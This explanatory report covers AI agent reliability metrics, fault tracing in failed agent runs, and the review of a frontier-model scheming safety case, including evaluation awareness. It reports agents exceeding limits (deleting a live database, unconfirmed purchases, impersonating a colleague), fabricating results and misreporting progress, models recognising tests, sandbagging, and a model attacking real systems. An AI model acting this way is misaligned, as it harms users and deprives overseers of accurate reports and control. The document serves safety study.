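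Rollback also requires somebody to keep the old version running. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, although some users considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Those users may just be used to the older model, and running every old version forever would be expensive. But once a model has been retired, its users cannot go back to it, even if the company has kept a copy. People who depend on one version for important work should compare it with its replacement on their own tasks while both are available.

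## Reliability of AI agents, measured apart from accuracy

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system to complete a task over many steps. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent acts on its own answers. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to make such changes. Earlier that year, a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it made a $31.43 purchase without asking for confirmation.

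Developers usually rate agents by accuracy, the share of benchmark tasks an agent completes. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same fifth while the other fails on a different fifth every day. The first agent's owner can give the failing tasks to people, but the second's has to check everything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, ICML, 2026) therefore measures how agents succeed and fail separately from how often they succeed.

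They use "reliability" in a broader sense than the classical one. It is closer to dependability, but excludes availability and maintainability, which depend more on the servers than on the agent.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The four dimensions come from standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants, which share the same concerns under different names.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
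|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats and interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it has failed? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how bad is the result? | Compliance, severity of harm |

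If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

This gives 0.2² = 0.04 at p = 0.6 and 0.8² = 0.64 at p = 0.9. Two runs of the same task have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and C is 1 minus twice that probability. The runs differ 48% of the time at p = 0.6, close to the 50% for two fair coin tosses, and 18% of the time at p = 0.9.

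An agent that always fails a task has p = 0 and gets a perfect score of 1 on it. This is intentional, because the metric measures only whether the outcome is the same every time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent with 60% accuracy scores 0.04 if it has a 60% chance of success on every task, and 1 if it always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest.

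The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. It divided the variance of the outcomes by p(1 − p) to remove the effect of accuracy. With five runs, the sample variance of a yes-or-no outcome is always 1.25 times p(1 − p), so every task with mixed results got the same score, whether the agent failed once or four times. The ICML version corrects this. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the first version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which comes from the old formula.

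Predictability depends on the confidence that agents report after each task. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures how well the confidence separates successes from failures, using the same AUC as the sepsis studies. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed.

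The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. An agent with the same accuracy that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. For safety, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99, so they leave safety out of the overall score, which is the average of the other three dimensions.

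### The experiments

The ICML version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and tests them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

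Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set it to always choose the most probable next token, leaving only small sources of variation such as rounding and server load. Agents in ordinary use often choose tokens with more randomness, so they may be less consistent than these results suggest.

The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the formats of data and tools, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. The agent may have seen fewer errors than this, because the fault-injection program in the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases. If the experiments ran this way, an error reached the agent on about 2% of calls.

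### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench, which has fixed tools and rules, and less on GAIA, where agents have to cope with the open web.

Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Older models were often highly confident about tasks they had failed, while newer ones, especially Claude models, gave more realistic confidence estimates. All the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged these violations, so the safety figures also depend on its accuracy.

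Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks failed, improved little. On GAIA, models became better at estimating how often they succeed, but their discrimination stagnated or got worse. On τ-bench, setting aside the tasks a model was least confident about generally worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Outcome consistency also remained low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. The order can matter even if every run succeeds. If an agent charges a customer's card before checking the stock and is interrupted between the two steps, the customer may have paid for an item that is sold out.

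Most models scored near the maximum for handling tool faults and changed formats, although the tool-fault scores may be high partly because the test was mild. Models varied much more in how they responded to reworded instructions. Rewording had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to an entirely different search.

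The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Either could have a different reliability profile.

### Would more capable models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that building more capable models would make it unnecessary to measure reliability separately only if those models were perfectly accurate. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can safely be certain of every answer, but they say current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

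In their summary of the first version, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes unattended work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection would take agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

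Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 990 right. If it reports its lowest confidence on the 10 wrong ones, an employee can find them all by checking 10 refunds. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, checking 500 refunds will find only about 5 of the mistakes. High accuracy can't make up for such uninformative confidence when a single wrong refund is expensive, but the problem hardly matters for a writing assistant whose user reads every draft.

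However, the metrics separate reliability from accuracy less cleanly than the researchers intended. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 60% to 90%, its outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.64. An agent that always reports its true average success rate as its confidence has a Brier score of 0.79 at 70% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%, although its confidence is equally useless for finding mistakes in both cases. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy. Discrimination has no such built-in link to accuracy, so its lack of improvement is the best evidence in the study that capability alone is not enough for reliability.

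### From a benchmark to a claim about use

None of these scores gives the probability that an agent will fail a particular customer. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about that probability has to specify the users, the conditions, what counts as a failure and how uncertain the estimate is. The claim also needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of request occurs.

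In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Users who send different mixes of such requests will therefore see different failure rates, just as a frozen model fails more often in a fleet that does more of its driving at night.

Zhao also distinguishes tests for finding faults from tests for estimating how often failures will occur. A study of IBM software found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Over 50 years, removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. Like the TaxiNet tests, a benchmark full of hard tasks can reveal faults without showing the failure rate in ordinary use.

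As an example of a proper claim, Zhao proposes accepting a customer-support model only if testers are 95% confident that it seriously fails in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. By the reasoning used for Waymo's mileage, testers would need 119 independent, representative conversations without a serious failure. Several conversations about the same billing error would count for less because they are not independent.

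Rabanser and colleagues largely agree that agents will eventually need such definitions. They present their metrics as a first step, because agents' tasks are so open-ended that nobody has yet settled what counts as normal conditions or as a failure.

### Tracing a fault through a failed run

Scores also do not show where a run went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs in which several agents shared a task.

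They illustrate the method with a separate run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename the account, the resulting error was the false belief that Alex Turner had received the question, and the failure was that the server never started.

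For each run, the annotator looks for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. It then traces the resulting wrong belief from step to step and records whether anything in the log contradicted it, whether any agent noticed, and how the agents responded. Finally, it judges which safeguards could have detected and corrected the fault.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, read every log in full and annotated it. Wang and colleagues compared its results with existing human labels for 88 runs, which mark the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the origin of the failure at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin isn't necessarily a mistake, since a wrong assumption can enter a plan long before an agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well Claude agreed with people using the same method.

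In those 88 runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that the agent had never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

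These figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the collections contain only failures. If an agent noticed the evidence and recovered, the run probably succeeded and so was not included. However, Claude judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to some difficulty in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong belief or state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents repeated the same loop.

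A simple model shows how much real recovery could help. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run. Without recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of finding and removing an existing error, about 64% do.

In 26 of 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run, a failure that had nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. In 25 of these, the harness (the software that runs the agents) then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human labellers had blamed the coordinating agent for 4 of these failures and other agents for 21. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

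### Why retries, checkpoints and integrity checks work differently

Ordinary software can safely repeat a payment request if it gets no reply. It attaches a unique number, called an idempotency key, and the bank ignores a second request with the same number. But an AI agent writes a new request when it retries. If it first writes "pay £40 to Acme" and then "pay £40.00, invoice 17", a key calculated from the text will differ and the bank may pay twice.

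Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, LIMBO, in which leading models duplicated such actions in 56% to 74% of episodes. The episodes tested what models did when an action was still in progress or the system delivered a request twice. In another comparison on the benchmark, attaching a key to every action that changes data cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The harness should create one key for each intended payment and reuse it for every attempt. If no reply arrives, it should also check with the bank whether the payment went through before retrying.

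A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that engineers can restore after a failure. Restoring it doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. If an agent saves its state at 10:00, pays a bill at 10:05 and returns to the checkpoint at 10:10, the payment has still gone through but the agent has no record of it. It may then pay again, and security researchers have demonstrated double payments of this kind.

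To prevent this, the harness can log completed actions outside the checkpoint and give the restored agent the recorded result instead of repeating the payment. It can also hold back emails and orders until all checks have finished. If an action has already taken effect, it can only be offset, for example with a refund, and the refund can fail too.

Returning to an earlier state often would not help, even without outside effects. Claude judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. In the other 4, wrong information had already spread to state that agents shared. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgements. An inconsistent agent might choose a better plan on its second attempt, so 35 could be an underestimate.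 None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so the study provides little evidence about recovery from payments or deleted files.

A checksum can show that nobody has altered a stored record, but not that the record was true in the first place. If an agent summarises "not checked" as "verified" and stores the summary, the checksum will still match. The memory should therefore record where each fact came from and when, so that other agents can check the source. A rule against storing claims without a source would have stopped most of the fabrications.

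A second agent can check the first one's work, but the check adds little if both agents rely on the same faulty evidence. The second agent should therefore use a source the first did not, such as the bank's own record when checking a payment.

Some safeguards require no understanding of the task. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, found agents that calculated an average correctly and then repeated the same calculation until they ran out of turns. They propose a separate component, modelled on the Simplex architecture, that ends such loops. They have tried it only on recorded failures from four tasks with older models, but a limit on identical tool calls is easy to add and test.

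## A safety case for a frontier model, and its outside review

The agent failures described so far look like mistakes, but developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, also have to consider scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing cooperative. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in their paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme. Eleven months later, outside reviewers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a detailed critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

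### An argument from inability

The top claim of the safety case is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Similarly, a toy car can be safe because its motor is too weak to hurt anyone, whoever is steering. Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that the model has the aims its developers intended, which would be much harder.

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, together with the ability to act on that knowledge. If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and A for basic situational awareness, the argument is

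H ⇒ (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

DeepMind supports the first line partly by comparing the model with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. It cites other researchers on situational awareness, and it bases the second line on tests.

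Barrett and colleagues want developers to show that the model lacks both abilities, even though the "or" in the argument means that one missing ability is enough. Their reason is that a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would spoil both sets of results at once. If the tests leave a 10% doubt about each ability, the chance that the model has both is only 1% if the doubts are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they are not. They add that a model's surroundings can supply what it lacks, as when a prompt contains facts about its situation that the model could not have worked out.

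### What the tests can support

DeepMind ran five stealth tests, which checked, for example, whether a model could do something forbidden without a monitor noticing. It compared the results with those of a few people. In the 11 situational awareness tests, an agent could finish its task only by working out something about its own setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did badly on the situational awareness tests and on the hardest stealth tests.

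Barrett and colleagues judged how much more likely such results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the behaviour these tests measure, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. They gave no numbers because any would be highly subjective.

An example with invented numbers shows why the variety of tests matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because it handles tools clumsily. Each failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. Starting from even odds, 11 independent failures would raise the probability that it lacks awareness to 99.4%. However, nine of DeepMind's 11 tests depend on noticing the same kind of obstacle, so the reviewers count only about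 three distinct tests. Three independent failures would raise the probability to 80%.

### How the reviewers worked, and what was missing

The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method in which authors record and answer every doubt. To offset confirmation bias, they set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone. The group then divided up the work of modelling the system, tracing routes to harm, and checking every step of the argument. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

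The outside reviewers praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release those tests openly. They also found the company unusually frank about possible objections. Their main criticisms were about omissions.

| Missing item | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the safety case supported a real decision or was only research |
| Definition of severe harm | How much damage counts; they assumed over $1 billion, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |
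| System definition | Whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools, memory, monitors and overseers |
| Description of the deployment | Whether "internal" use means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Criticality rating | How strong the evidence has to be, given the possible harm |
| Quantified residual risk | How much risk remains after the known objections, and why it is acceptable |

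The safety case does not define the system, and this omission affects everything else in it. The reviewers wrote their own description, which lists 11 components, including the store of past work, the access rules and the people who can stop the system. DeepMind's tests cover only one of them, the language model.

The reviewers rated the criticality themselves, with the same factors that ISO 26262 uses to rate hazards in cars. They judged it high, which in a car or an aircraft would require a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

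The reviewers also attacked the comparison with employees. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither required stealth. These cases refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, although Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. They are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because both were accidents. Société Générale, which the reviewers mentioned only briefly, is a better example. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid enormous bets from its controls.

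The reviewers' findings show that the published argument could not by itself justify releasing the model. But they do not show that Google released it carelessly, because some of the missing documents may exist inside Google, and the reviewers applied the standard for a release decision to what may have been a research paper.

### When a safety case expires

DeepMind said its safety case would also cover the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The review alone took three months, and the four months had long passed by the time it appeared. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not tie this period to anything measurable. Developers are working to improve models' planning and understanding of people, abilities that make a model more useful but could also make it better at scheming.

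They recommend setting validity boundaries and re-evaluation triggers. Validity boundaries are explicit conditions, such as a model version, a deployment or a capability threshold, outside which the safety case no longer holds. Re-evaluation triggers are events that require someone to reassess the case, such as an update, a jump in test results or news of a new threat. The case may still be valid after a trigger. For example, if another company reports that a similar model evaded its monitor, the developers have to reassess their own case but may find that it still holds.

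An invented coding assistant can show how both work. Its safety case has these boundaries.

| Condition | Boundary |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 |
| Users | 200 researchers, who approve every change to the code |
| Tools | File editing in a sandbox, with no internet access and no memory between sessions |
| Capability | Solves fewer than 10% of situational-awareness tests, with 95% confidence |

Version 1.0 solves 4 of 100 tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so it just meets the last condition.

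In March, the team gives the assistant a notebook that it can reread in later sessions. The model's parameters haven't changed, and the result of 4 in 100 is still correct. But the model started afresh in each of those tests, and with a notebook it can collect facts about its overseers over several weeks. The safety case stops being valid on the day the team switches the notebook on, even if nothing has gone wrong. The team can either remove the notebook or repeat the tests with notebooks filled during long use.

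In May, the team fine-tunes the model on code reviews, which triggers a re-evaluation. The new version solves 9 of 100 tests, but the interval now extends to 16.4%, so the team can no longer claim that the true rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 9%, supporting that claim would take more than 3,000 tests. The team would probably do better to keep version 1.0 or build a new argument based on stronger oversight.

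Anthropic has made both small and large revisions to its published risk assessments. Three days after issuing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a changelog. One entry clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. In August 2026, after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

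Safety cases for changing systems could also reuse standard arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four patterns. One covers abilities that developers discover only after training. Another compares a system's risk with that of an existing system when the right answers are not known for certain. A third covers updates and redeployment, and the fourth bases acceptance on risk thresholds. The paper illustrates the approach with a system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

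The comparison pattern needs care, because many existing systems were never certified either. Small losses can also accumulate if developers always compare a new version with the last one, which is why the FDA requires a comparison with the original medical device. Lee and colleagues point out that companies that build on someone else's model might not know that a boundary has been crossed, because the supplier may change the model without notice.

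### A model that recognises the test

Unlike a brake or a valve, a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. Conventional products can also be made to cheat on tests, but somebody has to design the cheating, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut emissions during laboratory tests.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave four models the role of a research assistant in an AI company. It looked for sabotage of safety research and checked whether the models could tell tests from real use. AISI also summarised tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them through its test software to find out whether models could recognise a test from the task itself.

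The models are getting better at recognising tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the share of interactions in which the model said so fell from 11% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only the suspicions a model expressed would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

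UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

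To see the effect on evidence, let q be the share of tests that a model recognises, b₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and b₂ its rate when it suspects nothing. The tests then show

observed rate = q b₁ + (1 − q) b₂

In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so b₁ is zero and only the unrecognised tests provide information about b₂. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests and sees no bad behaviour.

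| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Highest rate of bad behaviour in real use consistent with the results (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 80% | 60 | 5% |
| 96% | 12 | 22% |

The worst case may be far from the truth. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure, and it may behave the same way regardless. Whether its behavior changes matters more than whether it notices the test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic hardly estimates this effect. The company's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but did not establish how much better or worse that awareness made the model behave. Running the same scenario with and without the clues that it is a test would help measure the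 difference.

In UK AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

A model that can recognise tests has at least part of the situational awareness that DeepMind, in its safety case, says is missing. A similar case for a late-2026 model would probably have to rely on the model's lack of stealth alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims more cautiously that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness of tests is more common than the company believes.

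Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

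Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believed the situation was simulated. This seems right, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test is dangerous whatever its aims. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested was the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until someone settles that question, a safety case should not count the improvement as proof that the training worked.

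### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside reviewers can do more if they see how a company tests and uses its models. Barrett and colleagues would like trusted reviewers to run their own tests, read representative transcripts, observe the monitors in operation, and see how the results change under different prompts or conditions.

A company may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how its monitors work. In that case, the outside reviewers ask the company to state that further evidence exists, explain which part of the argument depends on it and, where possible, show the evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

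Preparing material for outside reviewers can expose gaps in a developer's own checks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside group that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. In all four incidents, the test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

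Outside reviewers get this kind of access only if the company grants it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. METR, an outside group, did test the model, but Anthropic chose who tested it.

### Are such safety cases premature?

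There is a good argument that they are. Barrett and colleagues, like Littlewood and Strigini before them, hold that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates expected of systems capable of severe harm. The evidence is weaker still when models recognise that they are being tested. A formal document could give managers more confidence than the evidence justifies, especially if they treat it as a form to complete before a release.

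The argument for writing safety cases anyway is that explicit reasoning is much easier to criticise. The review's appendix lists 20 objections to individual steps. DeepMind had already raised 10 of them, and the outside reviewers found the other 10, including the failure to test the model together with its tools and memory. Without the written argument, the reviewers would have had only test scores and a statement that the model was safe. But DeepMind left its own objections unresolved and still expected the safety case to hold, so finding a flaw does not guarantee that anyone will fix it.

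It is too early to use safety cases of this kind as the main justification for releasing a model that could cause severe harm. They are useful for smaller decisions that a company can reverse, provided it stays within the case's boundaries. The invented safety case above could reasonably justify letting 200 researchers use version 1.0 in a sandbox, but not giving the assistant a notebook, and the team would know this before turning one on.
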